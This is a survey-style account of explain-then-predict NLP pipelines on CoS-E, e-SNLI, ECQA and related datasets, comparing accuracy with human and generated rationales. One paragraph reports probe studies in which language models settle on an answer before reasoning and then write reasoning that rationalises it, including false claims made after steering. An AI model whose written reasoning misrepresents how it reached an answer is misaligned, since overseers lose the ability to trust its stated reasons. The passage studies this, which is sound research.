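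The human explanations that GPT imitated were poor, too. *Teach Me to Explain* reports that the misspelled sentence "rivers flow trough valleys" is the explanation for 529 different questions in the five-choice version, nearly 5% of the dataset, probably because one worker pasted it repeatedly. Sun and colleagues sorted all 1,221 development explanations by hand and found that 44% neither gave away the answer nor added background knowledge. One of these reads, in full, "This word is most relevant". The Salesforce researchers also released cleaned files, but they used the raw ones in all their experiments, according to the data's online repository, *Commonsense Explanations (CoS-E) Dataset*.

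Bad training text cannot be the whole reason, because the human explanations were still very useful to a classifier at test time. When Sun and colleagues later gave them to T5, its accuracy rose from 57.0% to 78.5%, while explanations generated by another T5 lowered it to 43.9%. Even a careless human explanation often reveals the answer, which its writer had been shown.

### Explanations for other tasks

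Rajani and colleagues also tested whether the explainer would transfer to tasks for which it had no human explanations. In SWAG, a system reads a description of an event and picks what happens next. In Story Cloze, it picks the right ending for a short story. They used the GPT trained on CoS-E to generate explanations for both datasets without further training, then trained BERT on the original inputs plus these explanations. Accuracy fell by less than a point on both tasks.

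In their blog post, the researchers described the Story Cloze explanations as containing information that pointed to the correct ending. But BERT was already good at Story Cloze and SWAG without explanations. Talmor and colleagues noted in 2018 that models had reached human level on SWAG, while BERT-large was still 33 points behind people on CommonsenseQA. An explanation that points to the right ending adds nothing when the classifier would have chosen that ending anyway, and a wrong explanation can still lead it to a wrong answer.

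## T5 pipelines: how much accuracy is lost at each step

A pipeline can lose accuracy because the rationale leaves out something the classifier needs from the input, or because a generated rationale is worse than a human one. Wiegreffe and colleagues separated these two losses by training the same model, T5-Base, for every step of the pipeline, on e-SNLI and both versions of CoS-E. T5-Base has 220 million parameters, so the two-model pipeline has 440 million, twice as many as the baseline.

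The classifiers that read rationales were trained only on human explanations. On CoS-E, the rationale-only classifier also saw the answer choices so that it could pick one. The CoS-E scores come from the development sets.

| What the label-picking model reads | e-SNLI (%) | CoS-E, three choices (%) | CoS-E, five choices (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 90.95 | 69.16 | 61.75 |
| Gold rationale | 97.67 | 84.84 | 68.63 |
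| Input and gold rationale | 98.72 | 90.42 | 80.84 |
| Generated rationale | 89.11 | 53.47 | 45.45 |
| Input and generated rationale | 89.32 | 57.05 | 48.98 |

The paper gives the last row as changes from the baseline (−1.63, −12.11 and −12.77 points), and the accuracies follow by addition.

On the three-choice questions, T5 scored 5 points higher than BERT when neither had explanations. With gold explanations, T5's two results are within a point of the 84.5% and 89.8% that BERT reached in the CAGE experiments. Accuracy with gold explanations therefore seems to depend more on the text than on the classifier.

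Generated rationales lowered accuracy in every case. On three-choice CoS-E, they lowered T5's accuracy by 12.1 points even when the input included the question, whereas CAGE's explanations had raised BERT's accuracy by 8.8 points on the same 950 questions. A later experiment with T5 helps explain the difference.

### From the best result down to the pipeline

On three-choice CoS-E, accuracy is highest, at 90.42%, when the input includes both the question and the gold rationale. Hiding the question lowers accuracy by 5.58 points. Replacing the gold rationale with a generated one lowers it by a further 31.37 points, to 53.47%.

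| Points lost | e-SNLI | CoS-E, three choices | CoS-E, five choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the input | 1.05 | 5.58 | 12.21 |
| Then replacing gold text with generated text | 8.56 | 31.37 | 23.18 |
| Total | 9.61 | 36.95 | 35.39 |

Most of the loss comes from the generated text, though the split depends somewhat on the order of the steps. On five-choice CoS-E, replacing human explanations with generated ones first lowers accuracy by 31.86 points, and then hiding the question lowers it by only another 3.53. The question helps the classifier much more when the explanation is good, probably because a classifier trained only on human explanations follows a bad one even when it has the question.

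Of the 36.95 points lost on the three-choice questions, the first 21.26 only bring accuracy back down to that of an ordinary T5 classifier. Replacing that classifier with the pipeline would lower accuracy by the other 15.69 points.

### Sufficiency and the hamburger question

The accuracy lost by hiding the input shows how far the gold rationales fall short of sufficiency. A rationale R is sufficient if I(Y;X|R) = 0, which means that once R is known, the input X adds no information about the label Y. Comparing accuracies is a rougher test. If the rationales are sufficient, a classifier should do as well without the input as with it.

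One CoS-E question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. The choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", and the human explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." This explanation is reasonable when read with the question. Without the question, the classifier has only a sentence about hamburgers and three choices related to them. "A good time" favours "have fun", but the input no longer shows that the answer has to be something people try to do. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that hiding the question changes the task. The classifier now has to match a sentence to a choice, which is not the purpose the annotator was writing for.

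On e-SNLI, hiding the sentence pair lowers accuracy by only about one point. Wiegreffe and colleagues attribute this to the instructions, under which annotators were asked for self-contained explanations. The task also helps, because the classifier always decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, while each CoS-E item has a new question. Accuracy falls most on the five-choice version of CoS-E, where explanations are shorter (7 tokens on average, against nearly 13 in the three-choice version) and have to single out one answer from more candidates.

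A small gap between the two gold conditions doesn't prove that the rationales contain sufficient reasons, however, since label leakage would close it too.

### An explainer has to choose a side

Kumar and Talukdar object that the explainer in an e-SNLI pipeline has to infer a label before it can justify one. That objection applies here too. Wiegreffe and colleagues give the example of a text with several layers of annotation, such as word senses and which pronoun refers to whom. An explainer given only the text has no way to determine which of these to explain. In CoS-E the task is fixed, but the explainer's only training signal is the wording of human explanations.

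To see whether training on labels helps, the researchers took rationales from a single T5 model that outputs a label followed by a rationale, and gave them to the same rationale-only classifier as before.

| Source of the rationale | e-SNLI (%) | CoS-E, three choices (%) | CoS-E, five choices (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 97.67 | 84.84 | 68.63 |
| Model that also predicts the label | 90.52 | 62.00 | 53.15 |
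| Model that only explains | 89.11 | 53.47 | 45.45 |

The model that also predicts the label produced more useful rationales on all three datasets, with a gain of 8.5 points on three-choice CoS-E but only 1.4 on e-SNLI. The amount of data probably explains why the gains differ. An e-SNLI explainer has about 549,000 training pairs and only three labels, so it can learn what an argument for each label looks like. Three-choice CoS-E has 7,610 training questions and 6,387 different answer options, so most answers appear only a few times.

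This model's own labels were right 90.81%, 64.84% and 55.61% of the time. A classifier reading only its rationales came within three points of those figures, as expected if each rationale mostly argues for the label already chosen. The rationales may not be better reasons, though. For the hamburger question, the model answered "have fun" and explained that "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do". This explanation doesn't support the answer, but it names it, which is enough for the classifier to choose the same label.

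Researchers can now look for such early choices inside a model. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five language models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four two-way tasks. Just before each model began its reasoning, they predicted its final answer with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored above 0.98 on spotting anachronisms and on judging social behaviour, and 0.81 to 0.96 on sports statements. Pushing the activations towards the other answer often changed the model's answer, and the written reasoning sometimes changed to fit, as when one model claimed that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found that they could sometimes read a reasoning model's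 decision to call a tool before its first word of reasoning.

Logical deduction was the exception, with the probes of Cox and colleagues scoring only 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning also helped most on this task, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, showed that a probe in the middle of the reasoning may pick up the word the model is about to write instead of its final answer. This is less of a concern for probes placed before the reasoning starts. On their multi-step puzzles, a probe placed there found no trace of the final answer, although Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of the puzzles after writing out its reasoning. The claim that an explainer must choose an answer before explaining it is therefore most convincing for one-sentence justifications like those in CoS-E, because a model that works out the answer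 step by step can choose at the end.

### The case for predicting first

If the explainer has to choose a label anyway, a system might as well predict the label first and explain it afterwards. Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, made this case formally. The probability of a label y and an explanation e, given an input x, factors in two ways:

p(y, e | x) = p(e | x) · p(y | x, e) (explain first)

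p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | x, y) (predict first)

The predict-first and explain-first versions are both exact, so neither is mathematically better, but they differ in training. The predict-first classifier needs only labelled examples, which are cheaper to collect than explanations, while both explain-first models need explanations. The explain-first classifier also usually trains on human explanations and then has to read generated ones, a mismatch that can lower its accuracy.

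Jang and Lukasiewicz tested this with T5-Base. Their explain-first classifier reads both the input and the explanation. They also trained a version on generated explanations to remove the mismatch. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| System | e-SNLI, 10% of explanations (%) | e-SNLI, all explanations (%) | CoS-E, three choices (%) | CoS-E, five choices (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
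| Predict first | 90.81 | 90.81 | 65.05 | 57.74 |
| Explain first, classifier trained on human explanations | 83.87 | 89.22 | 55.96 | 46.93 |
| Explain first, classifier trained on generated explanations | 90.16 | 90.34 | 65.13 | 55.94 |
| Single model | 87.65 | 90.91 | 64.11 | 53.43 |

The top row is the no-explanation baseline. A separate model writes the explanation after the label is predicted, so the explanation cannot affect accuracy, and the e-SNLI score is the same with 10% of the explanations as with all of them. When predicting first has the highest accuracy in this comparison, this shows only that the explanations did not help the other systems.

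In the third row, training the classifier on generated explanations raised its three-choice accuracy from 55.96% to 65.13%, only enough to match the baseline. Most of the accuracy lost in an input-plus-rationale pipeline therefore came from the classifier relying too heavily on explanations. This also partly explains the contrast with CAGE, whose classifier was trained on generated explanations from the start. CAGE's gain over the baseline may have come from combining two different models, whereas here both were T5-Base.

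The same remedy does not help a rationale-only pipeline. When Jang and Lukasiewicz trained classifiers on the generated explanations alone, accuracy was 51.61% with three choices and 36.15% with five, below the 53.47% and 45.45% that Wiegreffe and colleagues got by training on human text. A classifier that learns to rely less on the explanation has only the answer choices left to use.

Jang and Lukasiewicz conclude that predicting first is "always more training-efficient". On three-choice CoS-E, however, the retrained explain-first system scored 0.08 points higher, a difference of less than one question in 950. "Always" is therefore justified only by training time, and the extra time was a few hours spent generating explanations for the e-SNLI training set. Their baseline is about 4 points below the one Wiegreffe and colleagues got from the same model on the same CoS-E questions. Training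 settings evidently change accuracy by more than the 1.8 points between predicting first and the retrained pipeline on five-choice CoS-E.

Predicting the label first also means that the explanation can no longer serve as a check on it. For the premise "A bird is flapping its wings on the water" and the hypothesis "The duck is swimming in the lake", the system wrongly chose contradiction and explained that "A bird is not a duck." When given the correct label, neutral, the same explainer gave two reasons, including that not all birds are ducks.

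Later work also supports putting the label first for small models, but for another reason. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, trained three small models to write both a label and a rationale supplied by a larger model. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-2 scored 63.1% when trained without rationales, 67.2% when it wrote the rationale before the label and 70.9% when it wrote the rationale after. All three models showed the same ranking on all three datasets. A rationale written after the label cannot affect it at test time, so the gain must come from training. Shuffling the words of the rationales barely changed accuracy when they came after the label (69.6%), but cut it to 34.6% when they came before.

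*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gain in a 400-million-parameter model that judges whether prompts are safe. Training it to write a reason after its verdict added 4.0 points, while a content-free sentence of the same length added nothing. A small video model in *Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026) also did best with the rationale after the answer, better than a version that received the rationale as input.

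These results do not extend to every task. Wadhwa and colleagues' models still did better when they wrote the rationale first than when they wrote none, and Gemma 2 9B would have scored 24 points lower on logical deduction if it had answered immediately. On tasks that need several steps, a model that predicts first cannot use the computation that writing the rationale makes possible.

### When the rationale is a passage copied from the input

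In many tasks, the explainer only has to find evidence that is already in the input, such as the word "terrible" in a negative film review. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, used this idea to build a pipeline where one model copies out a snippet and a second model classifies the snippet alone. They also had people label texts from the snippets, which directly tests whether the snippets are sufficient to determine the label.

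*Explain and Predict, and then Predict Again* (Zhang, Rudra and Anand, 2021) introduces ExPred, which trains the extractor on labels as well as rationales. A BERT encoder feeds two outputs, one that predicts the label and one that predicts whether each word belongs to the rationale. Training minimises the label loss plus the rationale loss weighted by λ. A second BERT then classifies the text with every word outside the rationale replaced by a full stop. This second model trains on extracted passages from only the examples that the first stage labelled correctly. Training on extracted passages avoids the mismatch that hurt the T5 pipelines.

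ExPred was tested on film reviews, FEVER (checking claims against Wikipedia) and MultiRC (judging answers to questions about a paragraph). The scores are macro F1, which weights the classes equally, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Source of the label | Film reviews | FEVER | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reading the full input | 89.4 | 91.6 | 70.8 |
| Classifier reading human-marked passages | 89.9 | 92.1 | 75.9 |
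| ExPred | 91.5 | 89.4 | 69.8 |
| ExPred with an extractor not trained on labels | 81.4 | 79.5 | 72.5 |
| ExPred's first stage, which reads the full input | 88.4 | 90.7 | 71.8 |

ExPred stayed within about 2 points of the classifier that read the full text, whereas the T5 pipeline fell almost 16 points short on three-choice CoS-E. Training the extractor on labels raised the score by about 10 points on two datasets, which fits Wiegreffe and colleagues' finding about explainers, but lowered it on MultiRC. The first stage could already label the texts, and passing its passages to a second classifier added little, raising the score by 3.1 points on film reviews and lowering it by 1.3 and 2.0 points on the other two datasets.

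Sufficiency is more plausible here because a copied passage needs no outside knowledge, and the classifier often receives the question too. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) describes FEVER data in which the claim counts as part of the rationale, so hiding the rest of the input never creates a hamburger problem. A copied passage can mislead by what it omits, but unlike generated text, it can't introduce a new false statement.

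Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, ran the closest equivalent to the T5 test of sufficiency. They gave GPT-4 human-marked evidence from 300 documents per dataset, with and without the surrounding document. Removing the document lowered performance by 6.0 points on MultiRC, 4.0 on scientific claims and 9.7 on health claims. It raised performance by 1.3 points on clinical-trial results and 10.4 on detecting personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. The last gain occurred because copied text can also leak the label. Annotators marked only attacks, so an empty passage means that there was no attack.

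Human-marked passages can also leave out necessary information. In one FEVER example from Carton and colleagues, the claim is that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotator marked the release date but not the album's title, so the marked passage doesn't show which album it refers to.

For single texts, researchers usually measure sufficiency as

p(label | whole text) − p(label | passage),

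where zero means that the passage alone is enough. The result depends on the model as well as the passage. Carton and colleagues found human-marked passages less sufficient for RoBERTa than for much simpler classifiers on five of six datasets. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, found that good scores did not predict whether training a model to attend to the passages would improve its accuracy.

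The length of an explanation also limits accuracy. In the cancer reports used in *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025), the marked passages cover about 4% of the text and are often only a few words long. Classifiers trained on those passages alone did far worse than classifiers trained on full reports.

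## BERT trained on gold and on generated explanations

In Jang and Lukasiewicz's experiments, T5 relied too heavily on generated explanations when it had been trained only on human ones, which support the right label. Kunz and colleagues studied this mismatch between human and generated explanations more closely, using the e-SNLI and ECQA datasets.

### ECQA and the two explainers

ECQA (Explanations for CommonsenseQA) covers the five-choice questions. Its annotators explained why the right answer is right and why each of the other four is wrong. In her doctoral thesis, *Understanding Large Language Models*, Kunz (2024) quotes a question about what people do early in the day. The right answer is "eat eggs", because people often have eggs for breakfast. The annotator rejected "believe in God" because this "is not restricted to a specific part of a day".

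Kunz and colleagues split each question into separate yes-or-no judgements. BERT takes the question, one answer option and an explanation about that option, and labels the option "justify" (right) or "refute" (wrong). For e-SNLI, it takes the premise, the hypothesis and an explanation, and predicts one of the usual three labels.

Two versions of GPT-2 generated the explanations without being given the correct label. The explain-only version learned only to imitate human explanations, while the label-and-explain version also learned to predict the label through a second output. For each version, the researchers tested one BERT classifier trained on gold explanations and another trained further on that version's explanations.

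| Explanations in training | Explanations at test time | ECQA (%) | Recovered share | e-SNLI (%) | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 33.8 | | 89.8 | |
| Gold | Gold | 94.5 | | 99.3 | |
| Gold | Explain-only | 25.3 | −14% | 84.4 | −57% |
| Gold | Label-and-explain | 23.1 | −18% | 84.3 | −58% |
| Gold, then explain-only | Explain-only | 46.0 | 20% | 86.6 | −34% |
| Gold, then label-and-explain | Label-and-explain | 46.8 | 21% | 86.3 | −37% |

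### What the mismatch costs

On ECQA, where random guessing would score 20%, the classifier scored 94.5% with gold explanations but little more than 20% with generated ones, even though its input still included the question.

Accuracy fell less on e-SNLI because the explainers were right more often. If BERT followed generated explanations as closely as gold ones, its 84.4% accuracy would mean that the explanations supported the right label in about 85% of pairs. BERT is 89.8% accurate when given only the sentence pairs, so relying on the explanations meant following a less accurate model.

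Further training on generated text raised accuracy by 21 to 24 points on ECQA and by about 2 points on e-SNLI. Accuracy on e-SNLI still stayed more than 3 points below the baseline, so Kunz's statement in her thesis that this step "solves this problem" is too strong for that dataset. BERT could have matched the baseline by ignoring the explanations. It may have kept relying on them because, as with CAGE, the explainers' text was probably better on the training pairs than on new ones. FLamE, a later system that writes an explanation for each possible label, also trains its classifier on generated text.

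The mismatch could in principle be stylistic, since generated explanations are shorter and use fewer distinct words. To test this, Kunz and colleagues trained two more ECQA classifiers on generated explanations alone and then gave them gold ones.

| Explanations in training | Tested on the same explainer's text (%) | Tested on gold text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Explain-only | 40.6 | 52.2 |
| Label-and-explain | 46.9 | 47.9 |

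Both classifiers did better on gold explanations than on the kind of text they were trained on, so the change of style did not stop them from using the gold text. But they scored more than 40 points below the classifier trained on gold explanations. Training on unreliable text evidently teaches a classifier to make less use of good explanations. The 94.5% therefore depends on the classifier's training as well as the quality of the text, and if a pipeline's explainer improved, its classifier would need retraining to get the full benefit.

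Kunz and colleagues thought their results contradicted CAGE, whose classifier they described as trained on gold explanations and tested on generated ones. They suggested that the poor human explanations in CoS-E might have prepared that classifier for unreliable text. But CAGE's main classifier was trained on generated explanations, so the two studies agree that these can help a classifier trained on them.

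### Why ECQA gains and e-SNLI does not

The simplest reason for the difference is how accurate BERT is without explanations. It answers only a third of ECQA questions correctly, so even a poor explainer can help, but on e-SNLI an explainer has to be right about nine times in ten to be worth following.

The ECQA baseline is unusually weak. Talmor and colleagues got 55.9% from BERT-large on the five-choice questions, 9 points more than the best pipeline here. Kunz and colleagues used the smaller BERT-base, which may account for part of the gap. The yes-or-no format may account for more of it, because the classifier learned to judge each option separately, whereas a multiple-choice classifier normally learns to score the right option above the others for the same question.

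To calculate accuracy, the researchers compared BERT's "justify" scores for the five options and counted the question as correct if the right option scored highest. If BERT gives the right option 0.93 and the others between 0.88 and 0.92, the question counts as correct even though BERT has wrongly accepted four options. BERT might also correctly reject three wrong options but get the question wrong because it scored the fourth above the right answer.

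The researchers also reported macro F1 for the separate "justify" and "refute" judgements, and by that measure the results look quite different:

| Condition | ECQA accuracy | ECQA macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 33.8 | 37.8 |
| Trained on gold, tested on explain-only text | 25.3 | 51.4 |
| Trained on gold, tested on label-and-explain text | 23.1 | 48.9 |
| Trained further on explain-only text | 46.0 | 63.1 |
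| Trained further on label-and-explain text | 46.8 | 63.4 |
| Gold explanations throughout | 94.5 | 90.6 |

Generated explanations raised macro F1 even for the mismatched classifiers. But labelling each option by coin toss would score about 45 if one option in five is right, so the baseline's 37.8 suggests that BERT without explanations gave most options the same label. Beating that baseline is therefore weak evidence that the explanations were good. The gain after further training is more convincing because it appears in both measures, but it might well shrink or disappear against a baseline trained to compare the options.

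The explanations also differ between the datasets. Those in e-SNLI mostly rearrange words from the two input sentences. For example, given a premise about a man holding a torch and the hypothesis that the fire is large, the explain-only model generated "Not all fires are large." This adds no relevant information to the sentence pair BERT already receives. ECQA questions depend more on outside knowledge, which an explainer could supply.

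An explainer is unlikely to come close to the gold result on ECQA, however, because some gold explanations do little more than state whether an option is correct. One reads "Poverty is not an appropriate option." For a question about where an overflowing toilet might be, the annotator rejected "apartment" with "His toilet was not in the apartment." Nothing in the question supports this, and the annotator knew only that "apartment" was marked wrong.

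### Better-rated explanations were no more useful

Three of the researchers rated the explanations for 200 random items from each dataset by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether an explanation was factually correct and whether it gave a valid path of reasoning to the label. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers. The last row gives BERT's accuracy, which for generated text is the accuracy after further training.

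| | ECQA, gold | ECQA, explain-only | ECQA, label-and-explain | e-SNLI, gold | e-SNLI, explain-only | e-SNLI, label-and-explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the label | 68.2 | 51.3 | 32.0 | 87.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 |
| Factually correct | 59.3 | 44.3 | 33.3 | 86.0 | 75.5 | 81.3 |
| Valid reasoning | 49.0 | 28.5 | 10.7 | 77.2 | 67.0 | 68.8 |
| Adds new information | 17.3 | 12.6 | 21.1 | 5.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
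| BERT's accuracy | 94.5 | 46.0 | 46.8 | 99.3 | 86.6 | 86.3 |

On ECQA, the raters found valid reasoning in the explain-only model's text nearly three times as often as in the label-and-explain model's. That difference is too large to be due to chance, yet BERT did about equally well with either model's explanations. BERTScore, an automatic measure of how close a text is in meaning to a human reference, was also higher for the explain-only model, at 0.311 compared with 0.250 for the label-and-explain model.

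Some of the low-rated text is bizarre. One question is about what a stud bull was brought in to breed with. For the option "female", which is marked wrong in the dataset, the label-and-explain model generated "Cats are not called horses".

Kunz and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that such inventions may help by giving BERT extra context. For a question about how an archaeologist felt on seeing fake artifacts, the explain-only model rejected "painful memories" because it "is not a feeling". The label-and-explain model wrote an irrelevant sentence about people who fear being embarrassed, which might still have helped BERT choose a better answer. Only 21% of the model's explanations added anything new, and most of the new information across the examples the researchers flagged was false.

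Another possibility is that the label-and-explain model's wording reveals which label it favours. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that T5 wrote more useful rationales when it also predicted the label. A classifier could learn these patterns from examples, while a human rater would see only a bad explanation. The results fit this account. Before BERT had trained on either explainer's text, the label-and-explain model's explanations were slightly less useful than the other explainer's. When BERT trained on generated text alone, they were more useful by 6 points (46.9% against 40.6%), despite their much lower ratings.

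Gold explanations can also be very useful to a classifier when their reasoning is not valid. The raters found valid reasoning in only 49% of those for ECQA, but BERT reached 94.5% accuracy with them. For example, "Poverty is not an appropriate option" is worthless as an argument, but it rules out an answer for the classifier.

The evidence that ratings don't predict usefulness is narrow. It comes from one pair of explainers on one dataset, since on e-SNLI the two hardly differed in ratings or usefulness. The raters also disagreed a good deal, especially about the gold explanations. Ratings were still somewhat informative, because gold explanations generally rated higher than generated ones and were far more useful, though their writers knew the label.

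### Choosing an explainer

Later studies found a similar gap when a language model's prompt includes worked examples with explanations. The model reads explanations of those examples, not of the item it has to label. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) had four people rate 100 explanations by ChatGPT and 100 by humans, and three of the four preferred ChatGPT's. They then put eight examples with explanations into the prompts of five language models and tested the models on sentence-pair tasks, most of which were designed to cause models to make errors.

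| Model | No explanations (%) | Human (%) | ChatGPT, no examples to imitate (%) | ChatGPT, imitating human examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.3 | 53.5 | 46.4 | 57.1 |
| Zephyr 7B | 59.8 | 59.3 | 58.1 | 65.5 |
| Vicuna 30B | 61.4 | 59.8 | 58.8 | 65.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 60.3 | 57.7 | 48.1 | 63.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 69.7 |

ChatGPT's explanations gave all five models lower average accuracy than human explanations did when it had no human examples to imitate, though the difference for GPT-3.5 Turbo was only 0.2 points. With two or three human examples, it wrote the most useful explanations of all. A general preference for ChatGPT's writing would not explain both results.

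Scores for how faithful an explanation is to the model's decision process are also unreliable for choosing explanations. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) used two such scores to choose among explanations that models had written for their own prompts. Choosing the most faithful explanations brought small average gains across six benchmarks but lowered accuracy for some combinations of task, model and score. The two scores often differed on which explanations were faithful.

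If the aim is accuracy, the safer way to choose an explainer is to train a classifier on each candidate's text and compare the results on held-out items. This takes more work than rating a few hundred explanations, because each candidate has to generate explanations for the whole training set. It can also favour text that no person would accept as an explanation, so a system whose users will read the explanations also needs human ratings.

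## Fitting explanations to the classifier: one for each label, and joint training

An explainer that guesses the wrong label gives the classifier an argument for the wrong answer. Some systems avoid guessing by writing an explanation for every candidate label. Others write a single explanation but train the explainer on whether the classifier gets the answer right.

### NILE: three explanations for each sentence pair

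Kumar and Talukdar's NILE system has three explainers, one each for entailment, contradiction and neutral. Each is a GPT-2 model fine-tuned only on human explanations of pairs with its label. All three generate an explanation for every new pair, so two of the explanations support a wrong label, and the classifier, RoBERTa, has to identify the sound one.

The researchers tried three ways of weighing the explanations. "Independent" scores each explanation separately and picks the label whose explanation scores highest. "Aggregate" also uses evidence against a label. For example, the entailment explanation "A dog is a cat" is false, which counts in favour of contradiction. "Append" joins all three explanations into one text so that RoBERTa can compare them freely.

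The table gives accuracy on SNLI and on MNLI, which has sentence pairs from many kinds of writing. All systems trained on SNLI only.

| What RoBERTa reads | SNLI (%) | MNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pair (no-explanation baseline) | 91.49 | 79.29 |
| One explanation, as in ExplainThenPredict | 86.22 | 56.11 |
| Three explanations, Append | 88.11 | 61.33 |
| Pair and three explanations, Append | 91.12 | 77.07 |
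| Pair and three explanations, Independent | 90.91 | 74.84 |
| The same, trained to reject mismatched explanations | 90.73 | 72.91 |

On SNLI, RoBERTa was 1.9 points more accurate with three explanations, one for each label, than with a single explanation when its input left out the premise and hypothesis. When the input included them, every version scored within a point of the baseline, but none beat it.

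Accuracy this close to the baseline could mean that RoBERTa labels the pair without relying on the explanations. With Append it evidently does, since deleting the explanations at test time lowered accuracy on the development set only from 91.7% to 91.2%. Independent cannot ignore the explanations entirely, because without them all three labels get the same score. But if RoBERTa recognizes from the wording that it is reading an entailment explanation, it can disregard what the explanation says and just decide whether the pair is an entailment.

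To check for this, Kumar and Talukdar replaced each explanation with one for the same label but a different pair. Accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%, so an irrelevant explanation worked almost as well as the real one. They then added training examples in which the real explanation had to score higher than random ones of the same type. After that, the same swap cut accuracy from 91.3% to 35.3%, which is close to chance.

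This shows that RoBERTa now detects when an explanation belongs to another pair, but not that it uses the explanation's reasoning. Swapped explanations usually describe a different scene, so RoBERTa could reject all three because they don't match the scene in the pair. With real explanations, it could still use the old shortcut. A stricter test would use explanations that describe the right scene but contain faulty reasoning.

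### FLamE: a large explainer and few examples

Zhou, Zhang and Tan (2023), in *FLamE*, applied the same idea with little labelled data, using 16 training examples per label, or 48 in all for e-SNLI. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to explain a given label. In their example, men are playing frisbee in the woods, and the question is whether a group is playing. GPT-3 generates "Men are playing a game of frisbee" for "true" and "Frisbee is not a type of game" for "false".

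The classifier is RoBERTa-large, used with pattern-exploiting training (PET), a method that turns classification into filling in a blank. RoBERTa reads the premise, a blank, the hypothesis, the word "because" and one explanation, and scores "yes", "no" and "maybe" as ways to fill the blank. Three explanations and three labels make nine scores, and the highest one decides:

ŷ = argmax_y max_y′ f(y | x, e_y′)

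Here x is the sentence pair, e_y′ is the explanation for label y′, and f is RoBERTa's score for label y. RoBERTa learns to predict the correct label whichever explanation it receives, so a bad argument for a wrong label can become evidence against that label. The researchers also combined this classifier with a PET classifier that receives no explanations.

They tested FLamE on e-SNLI and on e-HANS, a set of artificial sentence pairs, each given one of two labels. Davinci and Babbage are versions of GPT-3 with about 175 billion and 1.3 billion parameters.

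| System | e-SNLI (%) | e-HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PET, no explanations | 78.3 | 70.7 |
| Davinci, no explanations | 78.6 | 60.6 |
| Davinci, explanation then label | 50.6 | 57.6 |
| Davinci, label then explanation | 70.1 | 55.7 |
| FLamE, one explanation from Davinci | 73.3 | 69.0 |
| FLamE, one per label from Babbage | 77.9 | 64.1 |
| FLamE, one per label from Davinci | 84.3 | 71.9 |
| FLamE, gold explanations | 94.5 | 100.0 |

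FLamE beat the strongest baseline without explanations by 5.7 points on e-SNLI and 1.2 on e-HANS. Its lead over fine-tuned GPT-3 models that also wrote explanations was larger, at 14.2 and 14.3 points with Davinci and 17.6 and 6.9 with Babbage. Relative to PET, the best FLamE system recovered 37% of the headroom on e-SNLI and 4% on e-HANS.

The e-SNLI result is unusual because the pipeline beat both the classifier on its own and the explainer answering directly. The explanations therefore did more than pass on Davinci's answers. As with CAGE, though, the gain may come simply from combining two different models. The comparison does not include an average of Davinci's and PET's label scores, which would help test this.

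The e-HANS gain is much less secure. For each system, Zhou and colleagues reported the best of five choices of training explanations. With one explanation per label from Davinci, the five scores ranged from 65.7% to 71.9%, a spread of 6.2 points, while the gain was only 1.2 points. A later version of Davinci reached 85.7% on e-HANS without explanations when the researchers put the training examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it. The same method gave 76.2% on e-SNLI, so FLamE still scored higher there.

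The five choices also help explain the e-SNLI gain. When RoBERTa trained only on explanations for the correct label, written by either people or Davinci, FLamE scored 78.2%, no better than PET. When the training set also included explanations for wrong labels, it scored 83.4% to 84.3%. The classifier evidently has to train on explanations for wrong labels before it can use the explanations at all.

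### Bad arguments with useful wording

The explanations helped even though most were poor arguments. Three of the researchers rated Davinci's explanations for 20 examples per condition. On e-SNLI, only 45% of the explanations for the correct label logically supported it, but 95% used wording typical of that label, such as "implies" for entailment or "not know" for neutral. On e-HANS, the figures were 42% and 77%.

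Zhou and colleagues suspected that the classifier was relying on these cues, so they randomly replaced the nouns and some of the verbs in the explanations. "The man is smiling, not frowning" might become "The sailor is creating, not working". This changed only 4.5% of predictions on e-SNLI and none on e-HANS. Using explanations from other examples with the same label changed 7.5% on e-SNLI and 11.5% on e-HANS.

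Some of this stability must come from the sentence pair, which RoBERTa still receives. But on e-SNLI, FLamE and PET gave different answers for at least 12.2% of pairs, so more predictions would probably have changed if the altered explanations had lost all their influence. The test therefore suggests that much of the content is unnecessary, but it does not prove the researchers' stronger claim that the cues are essential, because they never removed the cues while keeping the content.

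Cues help even when GPT-3 writes an explanation for every label, because it follows the instruction more reliably when the label is correct. On e-SNLI, 95% of the explanations for correct labels had the matching wording, compared with 75% for wrong ones. If GPT-3 always followed the instruction, the wording would reveal only which label it had been told to defend.

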